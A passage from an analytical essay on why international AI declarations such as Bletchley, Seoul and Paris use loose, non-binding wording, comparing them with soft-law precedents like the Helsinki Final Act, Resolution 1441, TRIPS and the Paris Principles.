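Bletchley scores low on all three dimensions. Its signers took on no legal duties, hedged their main promise to act, and gave no outside body authority over them. The Paris declaration of November 2026 has the same code, but a reader who gives more weight to its public repository and its unhedged promise of disclosure could reasonably score it {-,p,-}. Nobody outside the signers has the authority to decide whether they have kept those promises.

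The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles as a recommendation. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) count eight other countries as adherents and describe the recommendation as a political commitment to make best efforts. The principles are loosely worded. For example, one is that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe". But an OECD committee monitors how governments implement them, and Abbott and Snidal class substantial monitoring as moderate delegation.

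The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, but none of its signatories had ratified it by March 2026, according to Golpayegani and colleagues. Once it is in force, each party must take "appropriate" measures to give effect to it. The parties will meet to discuss how it is working, but no court will rule on it. The 1985 ozone convention also stated binding duties in general and often merely hopeful language. Two years later, governments added exact limits in the Montreal Protocol.

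Formal enforcement is uncommon even in treaties. *What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos 2012) examined a random sample of 234 international agreements and found provisions for punishment in 77 (33%). Among security agreements, the share was 17%. The lack of sanctions in the AI declarations therefore needs no special explanation, though their imprecise wording still does.

### What governments gain from softness

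Abbott and Snidal give several reasons why governments choose soft law. Dominic Ricottone's wiki page *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* lists their examples, and Shaffer and Pollack (2010) summarise the reasoning in *Hard vs. Soft Law*.

Soft agreements take less time and effort to negotiate and approve than binding ones. The United States banned the bribery of foreign officials in 1977 and wanted its trading partners to adopt the same rule. Other OECD countries resisted, and the organisation began with recommendations. It issued a revised recommendation in May 1997, and the binding convention followed later that year. The convention's preamble cites the revised recommendation (reprinted in Pieth 2014). The Bletchley Declaration was published about two weeks after a draft leaked, while the Council of Europe's negotiators needed about two years and then had to wait for ratification.

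Saving negotiating time is a reason to use loose wording as well as to avoid a treaty, because exact terms take longer to settle whether or not the text is binding. Avoiding ratification may be a reason to choose soft law, but it does not explain loose wording, and Guzman and Meyer think scholars exaggerate its importance. Many governments control their parliaments, and an American president can conclude some binding agreements without Congress.

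Soft law also protects sovereignty. Abbott and Snidal give the example of American resistance to the International Criminal Court. Abbott and colleagues report that at the 1998 Rome conference the United States demanded "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense", because loose definitions would have left more to the judges. A government that wants to keep its independence therefore has reason to favour exact wording when a court will interpret it. In international relations there is usually no court, so the governments subject to a rule also interpret it, and loose wording suits them better. The American signature in New Delhi fits this second case, since the text let its signers decide what their voluntary cooperation should involve.

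Uncertainty is another reason for vague wording. The drafters of the European competition rules banned price-fixing by name. They could not foresee every other harmful practice, so they added a general ban on agreements that distort competition and left the European court to apply it. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold for computing power and lets the European Commission change it. Ministers at Seoul in 2024 postponed the question of risk thresholds without appointing anyone to settle it. Governments can also limit the danger of an exact promise by giving it an end date. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos found that agreements are more likely to have a fixed term when uncertainty is high.

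Soft law also helps states with different interests or unequal power to compromise. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (Grimmett, 2006) describes the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from July 1996, as CoCom's successor. The Arrangement began with about twice as many members, and under its *Initial Elements* they merely "will seek, through their national policies," to keep sensitive goods out of the wrong hands. For AI, the best parallel is the OECD's principles, which the G20 used as the basis for its own. China and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, and could accept the ideas without joining the OECD or taking on a legal duty.

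The Wassenaar compromise also shows that soft obligations can be worded exactly. Its members agreed on detailed lists of controlled goods. The limit for computers, for example, is a specific calculating speed. Each government decides whether to license an export, but all of them know which machines the list covers.

### Exact promises that bind nobody

A government that makes an exact promise is more likely to be caught breaking it. Being caught does less damage to its reputation if the promise was not a treaty obligation, so governments should be more willing to accept exact wording in non-binding agreements. Guzman and Meyer agree with the legal scholar Kal Raustiala that a state should be able to get firmer commitments in return for accepting a non-binding form. The Bletchley Declaration is non-binding but does not contain firm commitments.

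Cold War rivals made this trade in their confidence-building agreements. The Stockholm Document of 1986 was politically but not legally binding. In it, the 35 Helsinki states doubled the promised notice for large manoeuvres to 42 days and lowered the threshold from 25,000 troops to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. They also agreed to invite observers to larger exercises and to accept a limited number of inspections each year without a right of refusal. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987.

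Abbott and colleagues list the Helsinki Final Act as a precise non-binding agreement, but elsewhere in the same article they call it only moderately precise. A single rating for a whole text, like Gastinger and Schmidtke's score, can hide the text's most useful promises.

Exact non-binding terms also occur outside military diplomacy. The 1988 Basel accord, which central bankers negotiated as soft law, set a minimum capital ratio of 8% for international banks. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty gives its parties a binding but vague duty to control exports, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's non-binding guidelines specify what that duty covers.

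The SALT II arms treaty is weaker evidence. President Carter signed it in 1979 but did not pursue ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Reagan administration then said it would respect the limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and Guzman and Meyer note that both sides kept to them for several years. Exact limits could guide behaviour without legal force, but the negotiators had written them for a binding treaty.

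Governments seem to make a similar trade-off between precision and legal force in their own AI rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and definitions were concentrated in guidance and strategy papers, where precision has the least consequence.

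This pattern would make sense if governments are more willing to be exact when less depends on it. But part of it has a simpler explanation. Many of the institutions and reporting channels predate general-purpose AI, so lawmakers could hardly have defined it. A definition in a strategy paper also requires nobody to do anything, unlike a promise to give 42 days' notice. The study is at least evidence against the idea that governments lack the vocabulary to be exact about AI.

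### Purposes that need exact wording

Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations of soft law, and three of them would give governments a reason to write precisely. The simplest is coordination. For example, European port authorities inspect ships by common procedures under a 1982 memorandum. Once they have agreed on a procedure, none of them gains much by departing from it, so they do not need a treaty, but they do need to know what the procedure is. Similarly, the November 2026 promise to publish evaluation results in a standard format will be of little use until somebody specifies the format.

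Their second explanation concerns the damage from broken agreements. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation and may face retaliation, and nobody gains what it loses. By contrast, when a company breaks a contract, a court can make it pay the other side, so one side's loss is the other's gain. Hard law deters more violations than soft law, but each violation does more damage.

Some invented numbers show how the balance can favour soft law. Suppose that an agreement is worth 10 to its parties if they keep it and nothing if one of them breaks it. They would keep a treaty 80% of the time and a declaration 70% of the time. A breach costs them 12 in the case of a treaty and 2 in the case of a declaration. The expected values are:

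Treaty: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6

Declaration: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4

They should choose the declaration. If they expected to comply with the treaty 95% of the time, it would be worth 8.9 and they should choose it instead. Vague wording could further reduce the loss from a breach, because nobody could prove that one had occurred. But in this example the parties to a declaration expect to lose only 0.6 to breaches, so vagueness could save them no more than that. It would also put at risk some of the 7 they expect to gain from compliance.

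The third explanation is that soft law makes it easier for a leading state to change a rule by openly breaking it. The guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group barred civilian nuclear trade with India, which has never joined the non-proliferation treaty. The United States decided this policy was outdated and negotiated a deal with India in 2005 and 2006 without first asking the group. The group's 45 members accepted the change in September 2008.

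Guzman and Meyer expect governments to leave room for such moves when they are unsure whether a rule will last, doubt that they could renegotiate it, and expect one state or a small group to lead. Those conditions seem to hold for AI, since developers in the United States and China build most of the strongest models. But the American move worked as a proposal for a new rule because it clearly broke the old one. A government could not amend a phrase like "as appropriate" in this way, because the phrase is too vague for a breach to be obvious.

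The last of the four does involve loose wording. Governments that want deep cooperation but can get others to accept only a vague binding rule may set up a court to interpret it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, that a state may use force in defence of an ally only if that ally has suffered an armed attack. The ruling formally bound only those two countries, but it shaped how the law on self-defence is generally understood. None of the AI declarations creates a court or refers disputes to one, so nobody has the authority to make their wording more precise over time.

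### Why exact words still have a price

Abbott and colleagues cite the US State Department's manual, which treats very general undertakings with no criteria for performance as a frequent sign that the parties do not intend to be legally bound. Koremenos attributes a similar observation to the lawyer Oscar Schachter. Vague wording might therefore help to keep a declaration from becoming a treaty by accident. But governments can prevent this more easily by stating the document's status. At Helsinki they specified that the Final Act could not be registered with the UN as a treaty, and in 1992 they put the words "Non-Legally Binding" in the title of their principles on forests. A similar statement in the Bletchley Declaration would have left governments free to be exact in the rest of the text.

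A better reason for caution is that wording from a soft-law text can later be used in binding law. Abbott and colleagues warn that even non-binding declarations can shape later law and weaken a government's objections to it. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both adopted close versions of it. A government that accepts a figure in a declaration may therefore later face the same figure in a binding rule.

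Shaffer and Pollack argue that governments use hard and soft law against each other as well as together, especially when powerful states disagree about who should bear the costs and several sets of rules cover the same subject. Most scholars had described soft law as an alternative to hard law, or as a supplement that prepares the way for it or fills in its details. Shaffer and Pollack's main example is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. The voluntary food standards of the Codex Alimentarius, a UN programme, became much more contentious after 1995, when World Trade Organization rules gave them legal weight. Negotiators then had reason to bargain over them as if they were binding.

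The same conditions exist in AI governance. The EU has a binding law with extraterritorial reach, the United States opposes that style of regulation, and the OECD, the G20, the UN and the AI summits all issue texts on AI. The Bletchley Declaration repeatedly refers to existing forums and avoids ranking the bodies that each government preferred.

This theory could explain why governments resist exact words even in a text without legal force, but it does not always predict vagueness. A state that wants to weaken the EU's rules might do better with an exact rival standard that other countries could copy. The drafting record also provides little evidence for the theory. The known changes to the leaked Bletchley draft weakened several phrases, but none removed a figure or deadline that might have reappeared in later law.

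The Cold War agreements had another advantage that the AI summits lack. Both alliances had large armies in Europe, so each gained information from the other's promise and could stop giving notice if the other stopped. Guzman and Meyer call this reciprocity, and it can sustain an agreement with or without legal force. The other governments at Bletchley would have learned almost nothing from a promise by Kenya to announce its largest training runs. They would have learned a great deal from the same promise by the United States, but they would have had to offer it something else in return, such as access to their markets.

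Exact terms also take time to negotiate. The Stockholm conference ran from January 1984 to September 1986, whereas the officials who prepared the Bletchley Declaration had to finish by the date of a summit. Lack of time is a less convincing explanation for the texts that followed. The Paris statement came out nine months after the Seoul summit and contained none of the proposals on risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to develop.

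## Was the wording left open on purpose, and for what purpose?

Negotiators with plenty of time can still produce an imprecise text. The United Nations Security Council spent eight weeks on the five pages of Resolution 1441, which required Iraq to account for its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and adopted it unanimously on 8 November 2002. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq and claimed the resolution authorised the war. France and Russia maintained it did not. The legal scholar Michael Byers concludes in *Agreeing to Disagree* (2004) that the Council's members knew their words would support both positions.

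Constructive ambiguity, the fourth of the five explanations, is wording left open on purpose so that negotiators can agree now and argue later. Some governments accept vague wording because they do not want effective rules but would be embarrassed to refuse to sign. Either motive can produce the same sentence, so evidence of the motive has to come from what negotiators did and wrote outside the text.

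### Two readings of Resolution 1441

The Council found Iraq in "material breach" of earlier resolutions. It promised to convene at once if inspectors reported further failures, and it warned of "serious consequences".

The British and American argument started from a 1990 resolution that had authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. On this view, the 1991 ceasefire suspended that authority without ending it, and a material breach of the ceasefire revived it. They also argued that Resolution 1441 required the Council to meet and "consider" the situation, but did not require it to take a further decision before anyone used force.

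Opponents of the war replied that the authority to use force had ended in 1991, and that a breach of the ceasefire could not revive the rights of individual states because the ceasefire was an agreement between Iraq and the Council. The Council had also left out "all necessary means", the phrase it traditionally uses to authorise force. After the vote, every member, including the United States and Britain, said publicly that the resolution did not automatically trigger the use of force.

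Byers infers intent partly from the effort involved. For eight weeks, some governments tried to secure an authorisation and others tried to prevent one, yet neither group ruled out the other's argument, though either could have done so in a few words. Some members proposed requiring a further Council decision, but the others did not accept this.

Byers cites two press reports that give more direct evidence. According to the *Financial Times*, the French ambassador in Washington urged the White House in February 2003 not to seek a second resolution. The ambassador argued that the legality of a war without one would be unclear, but that a war after a failed attempt to get one would be clearly illegal. James Rubin, a former American official, reported that the ambassador also suggested to Vice President Cheney that the two countries "agree to disagree". These conversations show that France was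 willing to tolerate the American reading in 2003, but they only suggest that it had accepted the ambiguity when it voted.

An older case is better documented. After the war of 1967, the English text of Resolution 242 called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", while the French text referred to *the* occupied territories. The French lawyer Guy de Lacharrière recorded that some delegates would accept the resolution only in English and others only in French.

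Each member of the Council had something to gain from the ambiguous wording of the 2002 resolution. The British government got a legal argument to put to a sceptical public, and the American government kept British support. France and Russia postponed the war and gained a small chance of preventing it. They also feared that the United States would otherwise justify an invasion as self-defence against a distant threat, which might have weakened the general rules on the use of force, and an ambiguous resolution limited the damage to those rules to a single case.

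Byers does not accuse the governments of bad faith. American lawyers tend to give more weight to a document's purpose, while many other lawyers give more weight to its exact terms, so each side probably believed its own reading. No court had jurisdiction to decide which reading was correct.

### Patents and "appropriate measures"

Open wording can favour one side. Under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, members may refuse to grant patents on plants, but the next sentence obliges them to protect plant varieties by patents or some other effective system. Byers thinks the drafters left this contradiction in deliberately, because they also agreed to review the provision four years after the agreement took effect. He expects the ambiguity to help supporters of plant patents, since the agreement's purpose is to protect intellectual property and later negotiators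 would have to argue within that context.

TRIPS also provides that "appropriate measures" may be needed to stop patent owners from abusing their rights, but it doesn't define "appropriate" or "abuse". Argentina and Brazil supplied their own definitions in 1996, when both changed their laws so that the government could, in some circumstances, let others use a patent without the owner's consent. Abuse could include an owner's failure to use a patent in Brazil and anti-competitive conduct in Argentina.

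The United States complained to the World Trade Organization about Argentina and Brazil in 2000, but the parties settled before a ruling. A ruling would have fixed a meaning that one side could not accept. By settling, Argentina and Brazil kept their flexibility, and the United States avoided the risk of an unfavourable precedent.

The word "appropriate" mattered here because the duties around it were binding. The United States could complain under a treaty, and Argentina and Brazil needed the word as a defence. A government that did nothing after the Bletchley summit would need no such defence, because no other government could bring a case against it.

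### Agreements that save face

Governments that oppose rules can also find loose or harmless wording useful. From 1968 a group of states led by Sweden, with Mexico, Austria and Yugoslavia, campaigned at the United Nations to ban weapons such as napalm, landmines and cluster bombs. The United States, the Soviet Union and their allies wanted to keep these weapons, but they were competing for the support of newly independent countries and did not want to look inhumane. In 1972 the General Assembly backed the Swedish side by 81 votes to 3, with 22 abstentions, and Britain withdrew its own proposal because it expected to lose heavily.

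*Deflective Cooperation* (Mantilla, 2023) uses archives in four countries and at the Red Cross to show that the opponents then joined the negotiations and steered them towards a weak agreement. Mantilla calls this deflective cooperation. The resulting treaty was the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the talks on autonomous weapons now take place. Mantilla describes it as a "face-saving institution", a compromise that states knowingly design so that it will not achieve its stated purpose.

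The opponents worked mainly through procedure. They moved the discussion of weapons from a conference of about 125 delegations to meetings of experts who could not vote. About 45 delegations attended these meetings. British officials had privately preferred to hold them in Lucerne or Lugano, because Sweden would have found it easier to gather support in Geneva. Western experts argued that the medical evidence against particular weapons was inconclusive, and few of the poorer countries had specialists who could answer them. The opponents also pressed for decisions by consensus. They never got this into the formal rules, but they obtained a gentlemen's agreement that everyone would try to avoid voting.

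The evidence of intent is unusually plain. In 1977 David Hughes-Morgan, a British negotiator from the Ministry of Defence, wrote that the ideal was "to be thoroughly hypocritical", appearing to assist the work while making sure it made no real progress.

Deflection can produce exact rules as well as vague ones. The convention completely bans weapons that injure people mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect, a rule the opponents could accept easily because reportedly no state had such weapons. The opponents also did not get everything they wanted. A week before the end, the United States dropped its objection to a limit on incendiary weapons, and Mexico secured regular reviews of the treaty. Mantilla built the theory on this one case and offers others, such as the Copenhagen climate accord of 2009, only as likely examples.

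### Three open phrases at Bletchley

"Existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" is the open phrase in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* that comes closest to constructive ambiguity. It covers the United Nations, the G7 and the AI summits without specifying which should lead.

The signers did disagree about that. At the opening session Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke of an international mechanism "with universal participation", according to *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance* (2023) in the state-run Global Times. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* adds that the delegation asked for more representation of developing countries and promoted China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Britain kept some sessions for like-minded countries.

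Later statements by China and the United States are further apart, though neither contradicts the wording of the 2023 declaration. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said in September 2025 that China supported the United Nations in "playing the core role". He also promoted a new global organisation for cooperation on AI. Five months later, Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI altogether.

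However, the wording slightly favoured one side's preferred route, as it had with plant patents. The only forum the governments named as an example was "future international AI Safety Summits", a series Britain had just started. They mentioned the United Nations only in connection with its development goals.

It is much less certain that the drafters intended this than it is for Resolution 1441. The public record contains nothing like the French ambassador's message, and no known draft shows China asking for the text to name the United Nations and Britain refusing. The officials may simply have reused a phrase that nobody objected to.

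The words "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" are different because they openly acknowledge disagreement. The governments wrote that their approaches "may differ" on these grounds. Li Zonghui, a Chinese law scholar, told Global Times that the EU imposes rules in advance, whereas China lets companies market AI first and regulates when needed. Both approaches fit the plain meaning of the text. The UN General Assembly recorded a disagreement even more openly in 1975, when it adopted, on a single day, one resolution that called the Korean armistice indispensable to peace and another that said no durable peace was possible under it.

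China has since put the idea of national circumstances more strongly. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that AI governance should uphold sovereign equality and ensure every country's right to develop AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). A government could cite that right to oppose limits on computing power that others consider a safety measure.

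"As appropriate act" lets each government judge for itself, so it is not ambiguous about who decides. The signers still described the agreement with different degrees of ambition. The UK government's summary of the summit refers to a commitment to collaborate further on a shared scientific understanding of the risks. Global Times reported that the signers had noted a "need for international action", and Li thought that a future model for dealing with AI risks had officially formed.

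The American government took a different view of which risks called for action. In London on the day of the declaration, Vice President Kamala Harris argued that AI safety had to cover harms that were already happening, such as an older person losing healthcare cover because of a faulty algorithm.

### Was Bletchley a way to save face?

Some of Mantilla's conditions held in 2023. The United States and China were competing for influence over other countries, and the public was worried about AI. In March, thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The governments agreed to study the risks first and act later, and they worked by consensus, as the opponents of weapons bans had wanted to do in the 1970s.

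Bletchley lacked one essential condition, which was a group of governments that proposed strict rules and could have imposed them on the others. Sweden's group had wanted bans and had the votes to pass them. Britain, the host, was the summit's main advocate, and the objectives it published two months earlier were already mild, so the United States and China had little to deflect. Studying the risks first also has an honest explanation, because scientists did not know how to measure many of them.

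China seems to have valued its signature as a credential. At the 2025 Paris summit, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, mentioned it alongside China's own governance initiative when she described her country's response to the risks of AI (*Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit*). But a government can be both proud of a signature and sincere about it. Mantilla needed confidential telegrams and instructions to tell pride from sincerity, and British files from 2023 will not normally reach the National Archives until the 2040s.

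### What became of the open points

In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 planned to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe. They said that they would work with companies, academics and civil society, but expressed only an "ambition" to develop proposals before the Paris summit, so a government that produced no proposal would not have broken its promise.

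Britain immediately described the ministers' commitment as firmer than it was. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said they would collaborate to "set" them. The ministers had agreed only to identify thresholds, and had not said that all countries would share them.

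Three countries on the Bletchley list, Brazil, China and Ireland, did not sign. Mexico and New Zealand signed but were not on that list. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but "is not part of the agreements". The British government welcomed China's part in the discussions and gave no reason for its absence from the text.

Companies went further than governments. According to the UK government's announcement, 16 companies agreed on the first day in Seoul to set their own thresholds for considering a risk unmanageable, with input from governments and safety institutes.

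In the Paris statement of February 2025, the governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They dropped the thresholds and the two severe risks that ministers had named in Seoul, which were help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight. The East Asian Institute's *China's Perspectives on Global AI Governance* (2025) describes how the summits had by then widened from safety to innovation, inclusivity and sustainability.

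France had signed the promise on thresholds and then hosted the summit that abandoned it. Widening the agenda can let a promise lapse without anyone rejecting it, but the French government was fairly open about its motives. President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France. The American government had also changed three weeks before, and the new one had little interest in its predecessor's plans.

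The scientific report that the governments had commissioned did better than the thresholds. An interim version appeared in time for Seoul, the full report in January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026. Both the thresholds and the report were due by the Paris summit, but the report also had a named chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a secretariat in Britain, and its experts could finish it without first getting governments to agree on a policy.

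The research network shows how an open phrase can later suit one side. At Bletchley the governments promised an "internationally inclusive" network that would include "multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral" work, where "plurilateral" means among a limited group. Ten countries and the EU then backed closer cooperation between safety institutes in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). The institutes' network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, without China. If a Chinese official objected that this was not inclusive, a British official could answer that the Bletchley wording allowed plurilateral work.

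The leaders in Seoul had also worded their support for such institutes so that nearly any country could claim to have one. The text on the Australian Government's site covers safety institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions". In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes, which became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

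### Do governments act on loose terms?

Negotiators who accept a loose clause usually hope that it will achieve something, even if less than an exact one would. Whether it does is hard to test, because governments tend to use loose wording for commitments they dislike. If they comply more often with exact terms, that may be because those terms require less of them. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, identified an agreement that largely avoids this problem.

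In 1991 fifty people from 35 countries met in Paris for three days to discuss national human rights institutions, which are independent public bodies that typically investigate abuses, hear complaints or advise on laws. Few people expected the meeting to produce a document, and many governments stayed away. Four participants, from the institutions of Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, drafted one behind the scenes, and the meeting adopted it on the last day without debate. The UN General Assembly endorsed the document, known as the Paris Principles, unchanged in 1993.

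Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards each institution in 107 countries had when it was founded. The Principles recommend eight of the safeguards firmly, mostly with the word "shall", including that a law or constitution should establish the institution. Nine others, such as the power to hear individual complaints, appear in flexible terms, usually with "may". The drafters left out the other five, among them a rule that governments may dismiss an institution's leaders only for good cause.

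The safeguards that got firm wording were no easier to implement than those that got flexible wording. Before 1991, institutions had on average 63% of the first group and 64% of the second. Experts rated the two groups almost equally hard to implement, at 2.54 and 2.53 on a scale of five. The experts answered long after 1991, so the Principles may have influenced their ratings, but the minutes also show that the meeting found the two groups about equally controversial.

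Among institutions founded after the meeting, the estimated chance of having a safeguard was 55% if the Principles omitted it and 74% if they recommended it firmly. Flexible wording made no detectable difference compared with omitting the safeguard. Authoritarian states responded most strongly to firm wording: their estimated chance was 42% for omitted safeguards and 81% for firmly recommended ones, compared with 60% and 73% in democracies.

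Linos and Pegram also compared institutions founded before and after the meeting. The table gives the estimated chance that an institution had a given safeguard.

| Countries | Wording in the Principles | Founded before | Founded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Firm | 65% | 78% |
| All | Flexible | 65% | 58% |
| Democracies | Firm | 65% | 76% |
| Democracies | Flexible | 65% | 64% |
| Authoritarian states | Firm | 65% | 81% |
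| Authoritarian states | Flexible | 64% | 44% |

The fall from 64% to 44% suggests that some authoritarian governments cut back on the flexible terms to offset the firm ones they had adopted. The fall is statistically reliable, but the comparison covers only 30 authoritarian states, and those that founded institutions early may have differed from those that founded them later in ways the model does not account for.

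Chile, which had recently returned to democracy, shows how a government can use flexible wording to do less. When it created its national human rights institution in 2009, most others in Latin America could already hear complaints from individuals. A government minister argued that the Paris Principles did not make this power indispensable, and Chile's institution did not get it. Human rights advocates who would normally defend an international standard had to argue against applying this one strictly.

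These findings come from one agreement and concern how institutions are designed on paper. A network of human rights institutions also gave an "A" grade to institutions with all the firmly recommended safeguards, which gave governments a reason to adopt those safeguards in particular. Linos and Pegram also find tentative evidence that China, Iran and Pakistan would have created institutions sooner if the wording had been looser.

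The study is relevant to the AI declarations because the Paris Principles are also non-binding, yet governments followed their precise parts. The comparison is less certain for the flexible parts, because Linos and Pegram warn that flexible terms might do better in an agreement that governments have negotiated themselves, as they did at Bletchley, though the Seoul promise on thresholds is not an encouraging example.

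### How the Helsinki Final Act gained weight

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is the best-known loosely worded text that did matter. It has the highest imprecision score of the 76 founding texts in Gastinger and Schmidtke's study. Thirty-five states negotiated it by consensus over two years. The Soviet Union wanted recognition of Europe's postwar borders. Western governments wanted promises on human rights, contacts between divided families and access to information, and West Germany also wanted to keep reunification possible.

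The result contained constructive ambiguity on both frontiers and human rights. The signers declared one another's frontiers inviolable, but also agreed that frontiers could change peacefully and by agreement. They committed to respect human rights and to stay out of one another's internal affairs. Soviet officials cited non-intervention whenever Western governments cited human rights. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko had reassured worried colleagues that they would remain masters in their own house.

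Citizens then used the Final Act against their own governments. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to document Soviet violations of it. The Czechoslovak opposition movement Charter 77 cited the Final Act the following January. The Soviet authorities imprisoned Orlov and many others, and the Moscow group disbanded in 1982, so the text gave dissidents little protection at first. But in Vienna in January 1989, the same 35 states agreed on more exact promises, including a procedure that let one government demand information from another about human rights cases. Historians still disagree about how much this contributed to the end of communist rule.

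Helsinki fits Linos and Pegram's results better than it first appears, because two of its precise promises helped the vague ones gain influence. Each government promised to publish the text and make it known as widely as possible, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. The signers also committed to meeting in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how they had carried out the agreement. There the American delegate Arthur Goldberg raised the cases of individual dissidents, which annoyed the Soviet delegation and some American allies.

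Governments at the AI summits have also kept their promises to meet again, but each host has chosen a new agenda, and the Paris statement of 2025 contains no report on the thresholds.

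## Is the technology too uncertain for precise commitments?

The fifth explanation is that AI is too unpredictable for exact promises. The promise on thresholds, for example, may also have lapsed because nobody knew where to set them.

The governments at Bletchley themselves cited uncertainty about the technology. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* attributes the risks of frontier AI partly to capabilities that "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". It also mentions "unforeseen risks" from AI-generated content and a "rapid and uncertain rate of change".

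The European Commission modeled the AI Act it proposed in April 2021 on product safety law, which assumes that each product has a specific purpose. Large language models have no specific purpose and might have fallen outside the rules, so legislators had to add new provisions, as *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) recounts. An equally detailed international text from 2021 might have failed to cover the models that governments met at Bletchley to discuss.

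### Known odds and unforeseen cases

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle what the parties must do in every situation that could arise. Lipman mentions contracts that require "taking appropriate care" or acting "with all due speed". Parties who fear circumstances they cannot yet imagine do not want exact terms to trap them later. They write "appropriate" and hope its meaning will be clear enough when the time comes. On this view, "as appropriate act" was sensible wording in 2023 for a technology that could surprise everyone.

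This defence covers only dangers that nobody has thought of. Governments can make precise commitments about a danger they can describe, even if they don't know whether it will occur. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that, within a year, some model will be able to guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. They could agree on a test for that ability and promise that, if a model passes it, the government of the developer's country will tell the others within 72 hours. If they are unsure about the 72-hour limit, they can set a date to review it. They can also publish the 30% estimate, which by Lipman's argument would serve partners with shared aims at least as well as a vague word.

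None of these devices works for a danger that nobody has imagined, because the drafters cannot name the event, design the test or estimate the odds. Vague wording may help here, but the case for it rests on intuition. Lipman thinks that economists still have no plausible model of unforeseen contingencies for analysing contracts left vague for this reason. The parties to a private contract can ask a court what "appropriate care" meant, whereas the governments at Bletchley left that judgement to each signer. Open wording would help them only if readers with different interests understood it the same way when a surprise came.

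### How 450 lawyers read a treaty about a new satellite

*Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil 2026) tests a theory that depends on the difference between general and vague words. If a park had banned "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885, the rule would have been exact, but it would not have covered the first motor car a year later. A ban on "vehicles" would have covered the car without amendment, because almost everyone agrees that a car is a vehicle. Canfil calls this convergent flexibility. Vague words produce divergent flexibility. Under a ban on "unsuitable traffic", for example, the car's owner and the people walking in the park could each defend their own reading.

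The 450 participants came from 62 countries and were advanced law students and lawyers with ties to American law schools. About 60% were still enrolled. They competed for roughly $25,000 in prizes by writing a legal brief, and the median participant spent more than two hours on it.

The fictional case takes place in 2039. Every country has ratified an Orbital Convention that limits each to 1,000 "restricted" satellites, but "permitted" ones do not count towards the limit. One country, already at its limit, has invented a satellite called XNS, and the participant has to advise whether it is restricted. If it is, launching it would break the convention, which has no dispute settlement procedure or right of withdrawal.

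Canfil varied three things at random:

- **The technology.** In the familiar version, the orbit of XNS differed from earlier ones only in detail. In the novel version, XNS followed a path that never exactly repeats, around the combined gravity of the Earth, the Sun and the Moon, which the drafters do not seem to have anticipated.
- **The wording.** The specific treaty referred, for instance, to a "planetary barycenter", the centre of mass of a planet and whatever orbits with it. The imprecise treaty referred to a "gravitational centerpoint".
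- **The client.** Participants advised either a neutral registration office or the government that had invented XNS and called it a top national priority.

Participants classified XNS and stated how confident they were, and Canfil combined the two answers into a seven-point scale on which positive scores mean "restricted" and negative scores mean "permitted". The table shows the average scores for the neutral client, calculated from the simplest regression in Canfil's *Supplementary Material for Convergent Flexibility*.

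| Treaty wording | Familiar orbit | Novel orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 2.2 | −2.0 |
| Imprecise | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Under the specific treaty, participants were most confident that the familiar satellite was restricted, but they were almost as confident that the novel one was exempt. Many argued that only a formal amendment could restrict the novel satellite. Under the imprecise treaty, participants leaned towards restricting both satellites, though with less confidence.

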